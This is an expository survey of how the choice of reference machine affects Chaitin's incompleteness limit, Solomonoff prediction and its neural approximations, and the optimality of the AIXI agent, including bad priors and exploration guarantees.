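Chaitin suggested that a theory's complexity in some sense measures its power. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective* describes criticism of this idea by Michiel van Lambalgen, Don Fallis and Panu Raatikainen. According to *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010), Raatikainen's main argument is that the limit depends heavily on the reference machine. For any theory, one can choose a machine on which the limit is zero.

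We can change the earlier machine, on which the program "1" prints a chosen string, so that "1" instead lists the theory's theorems until it finds one stating that some string s has a complexity above one bit on this machine, and then prints s. If the theory had such a theorem, s would have a one-bit program and the theorem would be false. A consistent theory therefore can't prove that any string has a complexity above one bit on this machine. With plain complexity, the empty program can run this search instead, which lowers the limit to zero.

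This machine is less extreme than one that stores a billion random bits. An ordinary machine can simulate it with a program that contains the theory and some search code. For set theory, that program takes several thousand bits, about the same as the constants for everyday programming languages. A difference of a few hundred bits between the limits of two theories could therefore come entirely from the choice of language.

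*Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?* uses a measure of sentence complexity, δ, that depends less on coding. It shows that every theory has an upper limit on the δ of its theorems. Changing the numbering of sentences changes δ by at most a constant, but the limit still depends on the universal machine, so it does not give an absolute ranking of theories.

The objection does not affect Chaitin's theorem itself. On any suitable reference machine, every consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic has some limit. *On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (2016) shows that an algorithm can compute a valid limit from the theory.

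Even with the machine model fixed, N isn't a good measure of a theory's strength. In February 2026, Matthew House adapted Wade's 432-state machine for ZF to two other theories. The version for Peano arithmetic, a far weaker theory, has 372 states, and the version for ZFC plus an axiom about extremely large infinite sets, a far stronger theory, has 493. Each change in strength altered the size by only about 60 states. In October, better programming removed 217 states from the ZF machine without changing the theory's strength, and the record for ZF is now well below House's figure for Peano arithmetic.

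More bits also don't necessarily make a theory stronger. Suppose we add a new symbol P to Peano arithmetic, with a million axioms stating at random whether P holds for each number up to a million. N rises to about a million bits, but the theory proves nothing new about ordinary arithmetic. By contrast, a single axiom of about 4,300 bits could identify the 215-state machine that runs longest before halting. With that axiom, Peano arithmetic could in principle prove that ZF is consistent, by simulating that machine until it halts and showing that the ZF machine hasn't halted after the same number of steps.

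ZF may also first fail to settle a machine at far fewer than 215 states. It can settle all machines with up to five states, so the threshold lies between 6 and 215. Aaronson conjectured in 2020 that it is at most 20. A reader's comment on his post *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* quotes him guessing that it may be 7, 8 or 9. The table of a nine-state machine takes 108 bits, which is much too short to hold the axioms of set theory in any obvious form. If that guess is right, programs that ZF cannot settle appear at a small fraction of the length at which Chaitin's theorem guarantees unprovability.

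## Solomonoff prediction, exact and approximate

Solomonoff's predictor is uncomputable, so Legg's construction doesn't defeat it. Its total error on data from any computable source is finite, however long the data go on. The bound on that total depends on the source's description length, so changing the reference machine raises it by at most a constant. Predictors that only approximate Solomonoff's have a weaker guarantee, in which description length appears as an exponent.

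### The universal mixture and its error bound

An environment is a source of data that gives each possible next symbol a probability, which may depend on all the symbols so far. It is computable if some program, fed with coin flips, produces data with those probabilities. K(μ) is the length of the shortest such program for the environment μ. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, combine all computable environments into one predictor, the universal mixture:

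ξ(x) = the sum of w(ν) × ν(x) over all environments ν, where w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)) / Z.

Here ν(x) is the probability that data from ν begin with the string x. Dividing by Z, the sum of all the terms 2^(−K(ν)), makes the weights add up to 1. Z is at most 1 by Kraft's inequality. Given x, the mixture assigns probability ξ(xa)/ξ(x) to a being the next symbol. This is Bayesian updating, in which environments that gave x a high probability gain weight and the others lose it.

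The error bound follows in three steps.

1. The true environment μ is one of the terms in the sum, so ξ(x) is at least w(μ) × μ(x) for every string x. Since Z is at most 1, w(μ) is at least 2^(−K(μ)).

2. Score each prediction by its log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the symbol that came next. A symbol that had a probability of ½ costs one bit. Over a whole string, the mixture's losses add up to −log ξ(x). By step 1, this is at most K(μ) bits more than −log μ(x), the loss of a predictor that knows μ.

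3. On each symbol, the expected extra loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between μ's probabilities and the mixture's. A standard inequality limits the squared differences between the two sets of probabilities, added over the possible symbols, to ln 2 (about 0.69) times this divergence. The total expected squared error over an unlimited future is therefore at most K(μ) ln 2.

For an environment with a 100-bit description, the expected total squared error is at most 69.3. If the data are binary, a prediction that is off by 0.1 adds 0.1² for each of the two symbols, or 0.02 in total. So on average the mixture makes at most about 3,500 predictions that are off by 0.1 or more, however long it runs.

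The count is simpler if the environment always produces the same sequence. A predictor that knew the sequence would have no loss, so the mixture's total loss is at most K(μ) bits. The mixture loses at least one bit whenever it gives the correct symbol a probability of ½ or less, so it can make at most K(μ) such mistakes.

### A translation cost of 1,000 bits

If it takes 1,000 bits to simulate machine U on machine V, every environment's description is at most 1,000 bits longer on V than on U. The bound on the total squared error therefore rises by at most 1,000 ln 2, or about 693. For a fixed sequence that takes 100 bits to describe on U, the bound on the number of mistakes rises from 100 to 1,100.

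| Predictions made | Largest possible share of mistakes, U | Largest possible share of mistakes, V |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 10 million | 0.001% | 0.011% |

After ten million predictions, the choice of machine hardly matters. After a thousand, the guarantee for V allows every prediction to be wrong.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) gives an example of how early predictions depend on the machine. A binary sequence begins with ten zeros. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. But another language could have the switch after ten zeros built in, making the second program shorter. Both programs output the ten zeros, so the data don't favour either. If the second program is ten bits shorter, it gets 1,024 times the weight of the first, and a predictor that uses this language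 expects the next symbol to be a 1.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the same problem with the word "grue", which describes things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. All the emeralds seen so far are both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" predict different colours for the next one. The universal mixture gives more weight to the green hypothesis only if that hypothesis has a shorter description on the reference machine.

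The bound also doesn't limit when the errors occur. A short program can print 10^100 zeros and then switch to ones, and the mixture will almost certainly mispredict the switch. If a system only predicts, a late error does no more harm than an early one, but an agent that acts on its predictions may be unable to undo the damage.

Averaging over all universal machines does not avoid the choice of a machine, because choosing the weights is another way to make it. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, studies predictors that give some weight to every universal machine and mix their predictions. Young proves that each of these predictors is the same as Solomonoff's predictor on some single machine, and that every Solomonoff predictor can arise in this way. This fits with Müller's failure to find a natural ranking of machines.

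Young's predictor keeps updating its weights from one sequence in a dataset to the next. The description length of the process that generated the dataset limits the predictor's total excess error, so the average excess per sequence falls to zero as the dataset grows. A poor choice of machine therefore adds a fixed amount of error for the whole dataset rather than for each sequence.

### When the predictor is only approximately right

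A practical way to approximate the mixture is to train a model on sequences drawn from it. The mixture has the lowest possible expected log-loss on these sequences. Li and Teng define the approximation gap η as the number of bits by which the model's total expected loss over the whole sequence exceeds this minimum. This makes η an upper limit on the KL divergence from the mixture ξ to the model's distribution ρ.

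They prove that the model's total expected squared error in an environment μ is at most about 1.1 × (K(μ) + η·2^(K(μ))). The first term is close to the bound for the exact mixture. The second arises because only a fraction w(μ) of the training sequences come from μ. If the model predicts badly only on those sequences, averaging over all the training sequences multiplies the extra loss by w(μ), so a gap of η allows an extra loss of η/w(μ) on sequences from μ.

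With a gap of one millionth of a bit, the two terms compare as follows:

| K(μ) in bits | Bound for the exact mixture, K(μ) ln 2 | Added term, η·2^(K(μ)), for η = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9 | 1.05 |
| 21 | 14.6 | 2.10 |
| 30 | 20.8 | 1,074 |
| 50 | 34.7 | 1.13 billion |

Each additional bit of description adds 0.69 to the bound for the exact mixture, but doubles the added term in the bound for the approximate mixture. Tromp's 130-bit translation from combinators to lambda terms would add at most 90 to the exact mixture's bound and could multiply the approximate mixture's added term by 10^39.

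Even a predictor that always gives 0 and 1 equal probability has a squared error of at most ½ per binary symbol, or 2,048 over 4,096 symbols. With η = 10⁻⁶, the worst-case bound is below 2,048 only for environments of up to 30 bits. The shortest known program for the sequence of primes on Tromp's machine is 167 bits long.

### A predictor that fails after a rare beginning

Li and Teng show that the exponential term is unavoidable by constructing a bad predictor. Suppose an environment always outputs the same binary sequence, which begins with the string y, and the mixture gives y probability q. The bad predictor copies the mixture everywhere except on the N symbols that follow y in this sequence, where it gives 0 and 1 equal probability.

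In training, only a fraction q of sequences begin with y, and each altered prediction adds at most one bit, so the gap is at most qN. Setting N to η/q keeps the gap within η. In the chosen environment, however, the data always begin with y, so the predictor makes all N bad predictions, each with a squared error of ½. If η is 10⁻⁶ and q is 2^(−50), N is about 1.1 billion, and the bad predictions have a total squared error of about 563 million.

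To match the upper bound, q has to be about 2^(−K(μ)). Suppose y is a string of n bits to which the mixture gives a probability of at most 2^(−n), followed by zeros forever. A program for this environment also has to encode where the n bits end, so K(μ) can exceed n by a multiple of log n. In the exponent, this overhead becomes a power of n, and the construction falls short of the bound by that factor. Li and Teng remove this factor by using strings that mark their own end: m ones, a zero, and then m bits chosen so that the whole string is hard to compress. For these strings, q and 2^(−K(μ)) agree up to a constant factor.

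The construction gives a different bad predictor for each environment. No single predictor can do this badly in many environments, because its gap would exceed η. If we draw environments at random with the mixture's weights, the approximate predictor's expected squared error exceeds the mixture's by at most η ln 2, which is about 0.0000007 for η = 10⁻⁶.

This much better bound holds because the mixture's prediction is an average of the environments' predictions, weighted by how plausible each environment still is. For any set of numbers, the mean squared distance to a point equals their variance plus the squared distance from the point to their average. Replacing the mixture's prediction with the model's therefore increases the average squared error by only the squared distance between those two predictions. The bad predictor above is consistent with this bound because, if its environment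 has a weight of about 2^(−50), an error of 563 million adds only about 0.0000005 to the average.

A model can therefore have an excellent average score and still fail completely in a rare environment. Li and Teng's main remedy is to train more on rare tasks that matter. If a family of tasks makes up a fraction λ of the training data, the model's average excess error on that family is at most a constant times log(1/λ) + η/λ. That sum is about 6.6 when λ = 1% and η = 10⁻⁶, however rare the family was under the original weights. Li and Teng also consider training on the square or a higher power of the whole-sequence log-loss, which penalises large failures more. Using the square replaces η/w(μ) in the bound with its square root, where η is now the gap in the new objective, and adds a term that grows logarithmically with sequence length.

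Li and Teng also prove a version for models trained on a finite sample. The error due to the limited sample shrinks exponentially with the number of training sequences, but the constant in the exponent is tiny because, in their proof, it is proportional to the square of the probability of the least likely sequence. There are 2^256 binary sequences of 256 symbols, so the least likely has a probability of at most 2^(−256). The guarantee is therefore uninformative until there are more than 10^154 training sequences. Actual models may learn far faster than this proof shows.

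### Training on one machine and testing on another

The average-case result assumes that environments have the same weights in testing as in training. If the training weights instead come from machine U and the test weights from machine V, and description lengths on the two differ by at most c bits, Li and Teng show that an environment's test weight is at most 4^c times its training weight. One factor of 2^c comes from the description lengths and the other from the normalising constant Z, which also depends on the machine. The average excess error is then at most a constant times c + 4^c·η.

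Their more exact formula gives these values for η = 10⁻⁶:

| c in bits | 4^c·η | Bound on the average excess error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.001 | 7 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 21 |
| 15 | 1,074 | 1,014 |
| 20 | 1.1 million | 771,000 |
| 130 | 2 × 10^72 | 10^72 |

The second term is small when c is less than about half of log(1/η), which is 10 bits here. Over 4,096 binary symbols, the bound is better than the 2,048 for equal guesses only up to c = 15. At c = 130, the second term is small only if η is below about 10^(−78).

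The factor 4^c is often larger than necessary. If some environment can be described in 20 bits on V, then V's normalising constant is at least 2^(−20), and the second factor is at most 2^20 whatever c is. For c = 130, this reduces 2^260 to 2^150, which is still far too large to be useful. Over a long enough future, a translation overhead of 1,000 bits can become negligible for the exact mixture, but an overhead of 20 bits can be enough to make the guarantee for an approximate mixture fail.

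### Neth's dilemma

Critics of Solomonoff prediction often object that it depends on the reference machine. Defenders reply that mixtures on different machines converge. Each mixture gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it, so the two agree on which events have probability zero. A 1962 theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins then implies that, with probability 1, their largest disagreement about any event shrinks to zero as data accumulate.

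Another common objection is that nobody can compute the mixture. Defenders reply that one can approximate it, for example by stopping the search for short programs after a fixed time.

Neth argues that these two replies don't work together, because computable approximations need not converge with each other. Neth uses a computable "diagonal" sequence that Hilary Putnam described in 1963, built like the one Legg uses to defeat a predictor. The predictor never assigns the next symbol of its diagonal sequence a probability above ½, so it assigns the whole sequence a probability of zero. A different approximation may assign the same sequence a positive probability. The two then differ on which events have probability zero, so the convergence theorem no longer applies.

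Two simple predictors can polarise on the same data. The first treats every symbol as a fair coin flip. Its diagonal sequence can be all zeros, since it never gives 1 a higher probability than 0. The second gives a probability of ½ to the hypothesis that every symbol is 0 and ½ to fair coin flips. After twenty zeros, the second gives a probability of 99.9999% that only zeros will follow, while the first still gives that a probability of zero. More zeros widen the disagreement. Neth cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart (2018) that if one predictor gives a positive probability to something the other rules out, it also gives a positive probability to this kind of polarisation.

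Even if one accepted only approximations that agree on which events are impossible, each would still rule out some computable sequence. They would therefore all share an assumption about the world that goes beyond computability, and Solomonoff's prior was meant to avoid such assumptions. Neth also considers someone who adopts the uncomputable prior and uses the approximations only to calculate it. He doubts that a physical agent can have an uncomputable prior, since it can probably only represent and act on a computable one.

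The dilemma also limits Li and Teng's theorems. Their worst-case theorem implies that a predictor with a finite gap has finite total error in every computable environment. But a computable predictor has infinite total error in one such environment, its diagonal sequence. Every computable predictor therefore has an infinite gap over an unlimited future, and the theorems can apply to it only up to some fixed number of predictions.

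This infinite gap may build up extremely slowly. On the diagonal sequence, the squared error is at least ½ per symbol, and the sequence's description is only a constant longer than the predictor's. If the sequence's description takes 1,000 bits, the worst-case bound guarantees a gap of only about 10^(−290) bits after a trillion predictions. In practice, limited training and model size will cause a far larger gap than Putnam's argument does.

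Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, considers a computable predictor that mixes all programs of a fixed length and stops any program that exceeds a limit on time or memory. For any program within the limits, the mixture's total log-loss is at most that program's own loss plus its description length. Moving to another machine adds only the length of an interpreter to this bound, provided the new machine has memory larger by a constant factor and enough time for a running time of t to become a multiple of t log t.

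If the true environment fits within the limits on both machines, both predictors approach its probabilities and therefore each other. They can still disagree forever on other data, including their diagonal sequences. But computing a diagonal sequence means running the whole predictor, which runs a huge number of programs for each symbol, so it usually takes far longer than the limit allows for any one program.

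This reply replaces the claim that the predictor can learn every computable pattern with the assumption that some efficient program predicts the data well. Bushnaq observes that this often seems to be true in practice and says he doesn't know why. Neth's argument therefore refutes the claim that a computable prior can be universal, but it doesn't show that bounded predictors will keep disagreeing about data that an efficient program can predict. Neth notes that the result should not trouble Bayesians who already think a prior expresses substantive assumptions.

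### Networks trained on random programs

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, trained neural networks to approximate the universal mixture by predicting the outputs of randomly generated programs. The programs, in a variant of Brainfuck, ran for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and produced outputs of up to 256 symbols. This procedure would converge to a normalised version of Solomonoff's predictor if data, program length and running time were unlimited and the network could represent the result.

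Larger networks predicted better. Nobody can compute the exact mixture for comparison, so Grau-Moya and colleagues used a loose upper bound on its loss, based on shortened versions of the programs that generated the data. All the networks had a lower loss than this bound. Transformers trained on this data also became slightly more accurate on separate algorithmic tasks, such as reversing strings.

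Training used about 64 million sequences. An environment with a weight of 2^(−40) would have about one chance in 17,000 of appearing among them. The networks can predict such an environment only by generalising from others, and the worst-case bound does not guarantee that they will.

Grau-Moya and colleagues also proved that programs can be sampled non-uniformly. Any computable sampling method still yields a universal predictor if it gives every finite program string a positive probability and that probability falls to zero as the string gets longer. The result is exactly Solomonoff's predictor on some other universal machine, so changing the sampling method is a way to change the reference machine. In the programming language they used, a better sampling method produced 137 times as many interesting programs.

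*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) replicated the finding that models trained on the output of random computations can predict various unfamiliar datasets without further training, and that they improve with scale.

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) compares a fixed prior over programs with a learned one. In the paper's method, one network writes programs in a language similar to Brainfuck, and a second learns to predict their outputs. The first network gets a reward for programs that teach the second something related to what it has recently learned. Neither network trains on natural data, although the researchers used some to choose training settings.

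As computing power increased, networks trained on the fixed prior improved much more slowly than the self-play networks at predicting text, images and sound. They also showed little ability to learn a task from examples, while the self-play networks reached nearly 100% accuracy on three such tasks, including reversing strings. Networks trained on artificial grammars did better than the self-play networks on text and code, but worse on images, music and speech.

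The fixed prior makes slow progress partly because it rarely produces long programs. One program that prints the powers of three (modulo 256) has six instructions and an end marker. Each of these seven symbols is one of 19 options, so the program's probability under the fixed prior is one in 19^7, or about one in 900 million. Cowsik and colleagues drew 164 million programs from this prior and found arithmetic sequences such as the odd numbers, but no geometric or Fibonacci sequences. The learned generator found both within 512 rounds of training. Cowsik and colleagues estimate that the fixed prior would need more than 53,000 rounds.

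If we ignore the limit on program length, the theorem of Grau-Moya and colleagues implies that the learned generator amounts to a new reference machine, on which useful programs are shorter. A program that is 20 bits shorter on the new machine than on the old one appears about a million times more often in training. The constant in the invariance theorem, which the classical bound treats as a fixed additive term, here determines whether a pattern ever appears in a network's training data. All these networks have fewer than 25 million parameters, and it is not yet known whether the advantage persists in larger ones.

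It is uncertain how close any network comes to the mixture. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) reviews tests on simpler sources for which the exact Bayesian predictor is computable. For coin flips whose bias changes at unknown times, trained networks came within roughly 0.01 nats, or 0.014 bits, of the exact predictor's total loss over 256 symbols. Even with a gap that small, Li and Teng's bound for a changed machine would improve on equal guesses only if the translation overhead were below about six bits. Transformers failed badly on sequences four times longer than those in training, although the exact predictor still performed well. According to the review, the gap for universal prediction is still large and will never reach zero.

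*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) raises the more basic objection that a model can compress data well without having found the mechanism that produced them. It recommends estimating program weights directly by running large numbers of small machines, as Delahaye and Zenil did. Li and Teng's results support part of this objection, since a low average loss is compatible with very poor predictions in a rare environment. But the objection doesn't show that trained networks fail in this way. Testing that would require choosing environments with very low training weight and measuring the networks' errors in each one separately.

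## AIXI and the choice of reference machine

Unlike a predictor's guesses, an agent's actions affect the data it sees next. In 2000 Marcus Hutter turned Solomonoff's predictor into an ideal agent, AIXI, by adding a rule for choosing actions. Changing the reference machine adds only a fixed amount to the bound on the predictor's total error. Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that no such theorem can hold for AIXI. On some machines, an overhead of about ten bits is enough to determine all of AIXI's future actions.

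### How AIXI chooses its actions

At each step, AIXI takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1 from its environment. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every history of actions, observations and rewards. An environment ν gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward, which may depend on everything the agent has done so far.

The value V_ν(π) is the expected total reward of policy π in ν, with later rewards counting less and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. The agent's horizon is the number of steps after which the remaining rewards hardly count.

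AIXI doesn't know which environment it is in. It gives each computable environment the universal weight w(ν), about 2^(−K(ν)), and follows the policy that maximises

V_ξ(π) = the sum of w(ν) × V_ν(π) over all environments ν.

AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule as observations arrive. Its plans take this future learning into account, so it explores when it expects the information to bring more reward than it gives up by exploring.

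According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward under the universal prior, although another agent may do better in a particular environment. The paper also describes this prior as well motivated rather than arbitrary. But the prior's preference for short descriptions does not determine which language they are written in.

### Errors that never meet evidence

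AIXI's predictions converge to the truth on the history that its own actions produce, much as Solomonoff's do. It also learns to estimate the value of its own policy correctly, but it may never learn the value of the actions it doesn't take.

Suppose AIXI has two levers. The left one always gives a reward of 0.5 and the right one always gives 1. If AIXI starts out nearly certain that pulling the right lever leads to a reward of 0 forever, it keeps pulling the left one. Its predictions are all correct, but it gets only half the available reward at every step, and it never observes anything that could correct its belief about the right lever. Solomonoff's predictor can't get stuck in this way, because it sees the next symbol whatever it predicted.

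Leike and Hutter constructed two reference machines that make AIXI fail. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, added a third.

### The indifference prior

The first machine works against an agent that counts reward only over its first m steps. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. The machine reads the first m bits of every program as a mask and the rest as a program for an ordinary machine U. At each of the first m steps, it flips the agent's action if the mask bit for that step is 1, and otherwise leaves it unchanged, before passing it to U.

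The universal mixture corresponds to feeding the machine fair coin flips, so every mask is equally likely and each action is swapped with probability 1/2. The resulting action is then a fair coin flip, whichever action the agent chose. Under this prior, all policies therefore have the same expected reward, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

Experience doesn't correct this in time. Suppose action 1 yields reward and action 0 doesn't, and AIXI has seen this for 500 steps. The evidence suggests that the first 500 mask bits were all 0, but the bit for step 501 is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each step provides evidence about only one mask bit, and only after the agent has acted. An agent with a longer lifetime could overcome this, because the masking stops after m steps.

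### The dogmatic prior

The second machine is also effective against agents with no fixed lifetime. For any computable policy π, such as "do nothing", and any small number ε, the dogmatic prior makes AIXI follow π for as long as π's expected value stays above ε. Leike's thesis gives one version of the argument.

1. Let ξ be the universal mixture on an ordinary machine. Construct a second mixture ρ that makes the same predictions as ξ while the agent follows π. After the first departure from π, ρ predicts a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell.

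2. Combine them into a new prior that gives weight 1 − ε to ρ and weight ε to ξ. Every computable environment still has a positive weight, so this is a universal prior, and it belongs to some universal machine.

3. Suppose the agent has followed π so far. The two mixtures have made identical predictions, so the evidence hasn't favoured either. Their weights are still 1 − ε and ε.

4. If the agent continues with π, both mixtures assign it the same value, V_ξ(π). If it departs, ρ predicts a value of 0 and ξ predicts at most 1, so the expected value is at most ε.

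5. As long as V_ξ(π) is above ε, following π is therefore the only optimal action. The agent takes it, and the same argument applies at the next step.

AIXI never tests the threat, so it never learns that the threat is empty. It departs from π only if the reward it expects from following π falls close to zero.

For example, suppose ε is 1/1,024, doing nothing gives a reward of 0.01 per step, and pressing a button gives a reward of 1. If the ordinary mixture's estimate for doing nothing never drops below ε, AIXI receives 0.01 per step forever and continues to assign a probability of 99.9% to pressing the button being disastrous.

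The same prior predicts very well. It gives every sequence of observations at least ε times the probability that ξ gives it, so its total log-loss is at most ten bits higher. While the agent follows π, the loss is no higher. An overhead of ten bits raises the bound on a predictor's total squared error by about 7, but here the agent loses 99% of its possible reward because of it.

In another example from Leike and Hutter, AIXI earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can keep it following a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing. An agent that maximizes only the next reward departs from this policy. On the steps where the policy gives a wrong answer, the expected reward falls to almost 0, so the agent loses nothing by choosing differently.

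### The Gödel prior

AIXI is uncomputable, so Hutter also defined a computable version called AIXItl. It searches all proofs up to a fixed length for those showing that a particular program never overestimates the value of its own policy. At each step, it runs each of these programs for a limited time and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate.

Leike's third machine disables this search. Before running a program at step k, it spends k steps looking for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic. If it finds one, it reports 2, an impossible value because values never exceed 1. Otherwise it does what U does.

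If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the machine never finds a contradiction and behaves exactly like U. But if Peano arithmetic could prove that some program never overestimates its value on this machine, it could also prove that the search never finds a contradiction. It would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. So no program has the proof that AIXItl requires, whatever the limits on proof length and other resources, and AIXItl has no program to run.

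In this case the prior hasn't changed, because the machine gives the same output as U for every program and differs only in its definition. The bounded version of Löb's theorem fails in a similar way for a budget that always equals k but has a contrived definition.

This failure is easier to avoid than the other two. Leike proves that a program can approximate a policy whose value is within any fixed ε of AIXI's by revising its answer until the answer settles, although nobody can tell when it has. Stopping that program after a fixed time gives a computable agent that doesn't search for proofs, so the Gödel prior can't affect it, though the indifference and dogmatic priors still can.

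### What the bad machines cost

Leike's thesis gives upper bounds on the length of the interpreters between each bad machine and the ordinary machine U:

| Prior | Bits to simulate the bad machine on U | Bits to simulate U on the bad machine |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | K(U) + K(m) + O(1) | m |
| Dogmatic | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + O(1) | −log ε, rounded up |
| Gödel | K(U) + K(PA) + O(1) | 0 |

K(U) is the length of the shortest program that makes U simulate itself, which is at most 232 bits for Tromp's lambda machine. K(m) is the length of the shortest description of the agent's lifetime, K(π) that of the policy, and K(ε) that of the threshold. K(PA) is the length of the shortest description of Peano arithmetic that lets a program search its theorems. The O(1) term covers the fixed instructions that apply the mask, carry out the threat or run the search.

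The last column gives the extra length that an ordinary environment's program needs on the bad machine. For the indifference prior, this is the mask of m zeros, so a lifetime of a million steps adds a million bits, although the number m itself takes only about 30 bits to write.

For the dogmatic prior, the last column doesn't depend on π. Suppose π is "do nothing", ε is 1/1,024, and K(π), K(ε) and the fixed instructions add up to 300 bits. Simulating the dogmatic machine on U then takes 532 bits, and simulating U on the dogmatic machine takes ten. Both figures are below Tromp's 617-bit bound for translating lambda terms into combinators. A much more complex policy would make the first figure much larger but leave the second at ten.

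The Gödel prior needs at most a few thousand bits, because its search can use the 215-state machine for set theory. Peano arithmetic can't prove that this machine runs forever either.

### What is left of AIXI's optimality

In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed measuring intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. A policy's score is the sum of its values in each environment, weighted by the universal prior. This sum is V_ξ(π), the quantity that AIXI maximises, so AIXI has the highest possible score by definition if the test and the agent use the same reference machine.

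If the intelligence test and the agent use different reference machines, AIXI can get almost any score. Leike and Hutter first keep the test's machine fixed and change the agent's. Some computable policy scores close to the minimum, and a dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow it. Some versions of AIXI therefore score almost as badly as an agent that tries to minimise its reward.

"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" then keeps the agent fixed and changes the test. Suppose an environment pays 1 forever if the agent's first action is A, and 0 forever if it is B. If this environment has a weight of 0.999 and all others share the remaining 0.001, policies that start with A score at least 0.999 and policies that start with B score at most 0.001, whatever they do afterwards. A given AIXI therefore fails the test if we label its first action B. The rigged test adds only about ten bits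 to the description of every other environment. A similar change can bring a policy of doing nothing arbitrarily close to the top score.

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that every policy has this property, whatever the reference machine. If a policy ρ does better than a policy π in some environment, the two must choose different actions after some shared history. Another environment reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever if it doesn't. Since ρ does worse than π there, it doesn't dominate π. This environment is defined by a finite history and one action, so it is computable even if π isn't.

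### Looking for a better machine

Attempts to define a natural machine have failed, which weakens the objection that the bad machines are unnatural and that nobody would use them. Limiting the length of interpreters doesn't help much either. A limit would exclude the indifference machine for long lifetimes, but it would exclude the dogmatic machine for a simple policy only if it also excluded machines that people regard as reasonable. Leike and Hutter add that interpreter length has to be measured on some machine, so the limit still depends on a choice of machine.

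Young proved that averaging over machines amounts to choosing a single machine. Moreover, one can list only provably universal machines.

Still, the theorems show only that bad machines exist, and ordinary languages may not be among them. In an ordinary language, the environment's program has to spell out the threat, and adding "give reward 0 forever after any departure from π" might lengthen it by 100 bits. The threatening version would then have 2^(−100) times the weight of the plain one, so AIXI would depart from π for almost any gain. The dogmatic machine in the example makes the plain version ten bits longer than the threatening one, a shift of 110 bits relative to the ordinary language. The translation constants between actual languages are large enough to allow this, but a language fixed in advance is unlikely to favour one particular policy so strongly by accident.

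Laurent Orseau proved that no choice of reference machine makes AIXI learn to act well in every computable environment. Suppose that staying put gives a reward of 0.5 per step, while exploring takes a long stretch without reward and has never led to anything. At some point AIXI expects less reward from exploring further than from staying put, and it stops exploring for good. Now suppose a second environment is identical up to that point, but afterwards exploring leads to a reward of 1 per step forever. AIXI can't tell the two environments apart, so it stops exploring in the second as well and permanently gets 0.5 less per step than it could. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

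### Exploration and its price

If AIXI fails because it explores too little, one remedy is to make it explore more. Call the difference between the best value still achievable and the value of the agent's own policy its shortfall. Researchers have proved that several agents eventually have little or no shortfall, whichever reference machine supplies the prior:

| Agent | How it explores | What happens to the shortfall |
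|---|---|---|
| BayesExp | Seeks information for a whole horizon whenever it expects to learn more than a shrinking threshold | Its average over time goes to zero, if the horizon grows more slowly than time |
| Thompson sampling | Draws an environment at random by its current weight, acts optimally for it for a whole horizon, then draws again | Its expected size goes to zero |
| AIQI | Takes a random action at a constant rate | It eventually stays below any chosen ε, if the exploration rate and other settings suit that ε |

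Tor Lattimore proved the result for BayesExp in 2013, and Leike proved it for Thompson sampling. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) introduced AIQI, which predicts its own future rewards instead of modelling the environment. AIQI's guarantee requires its prior to give some positive weight to the correct prediction rule (a "grain of truth"), but the exact weight doesn't matter in the limit. No deterministic agent, including AIXI, can achieve this guarantee for an ε below one quarter, so randomness is essential. The paper also proves a similar guarantee for Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that predicts its own future actions.

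Thompson sampling escapes the dogmatic prior because it sometimes draws an environment without the threat and follows the best policy for that environment. A single positive reward after departing from π then refutes every version of the threat. Exploration makes the reference machine irrelevant in the limit, but each additional bit of overhead for environments without the threat doubles the expected wait. With ten bits, the agent draws one a fraction ε = 1/1,024 of the time, so it needs about a thousand draws on average, or about a million steps if each draw lasts for a horizon of 1,000 steps. With 100 bits, it would need about 10^30 draws.

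Random actions make an agent depart from π sooner. An agent that has two actions and picks one at random 1% of the time first departs after about 200 steps on average, whatever its prior. But if departing from π really is fatal, the agent also dies that soon.

Traps of this kind are the main risk of exploration. Suppose that in one environment, action A leads to a reward of 1 forever and action B to a reward of 0 forever, and that in another the rewards are swapped. No agent can do well in both without knowing which one it is in. The guarantees don't reflect this problem because the shortfall compares the agent only with what is still achievable. Once an agent has fallen into a trap, every policy is equally bad, so its shortfall is zero and it counts as optimal. An agent whose shortfall vanishes in every environment has to explore potential traps too, since any of them might lead to a high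 reward. Leike and Hutter point out that BayesExp has to take actions it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

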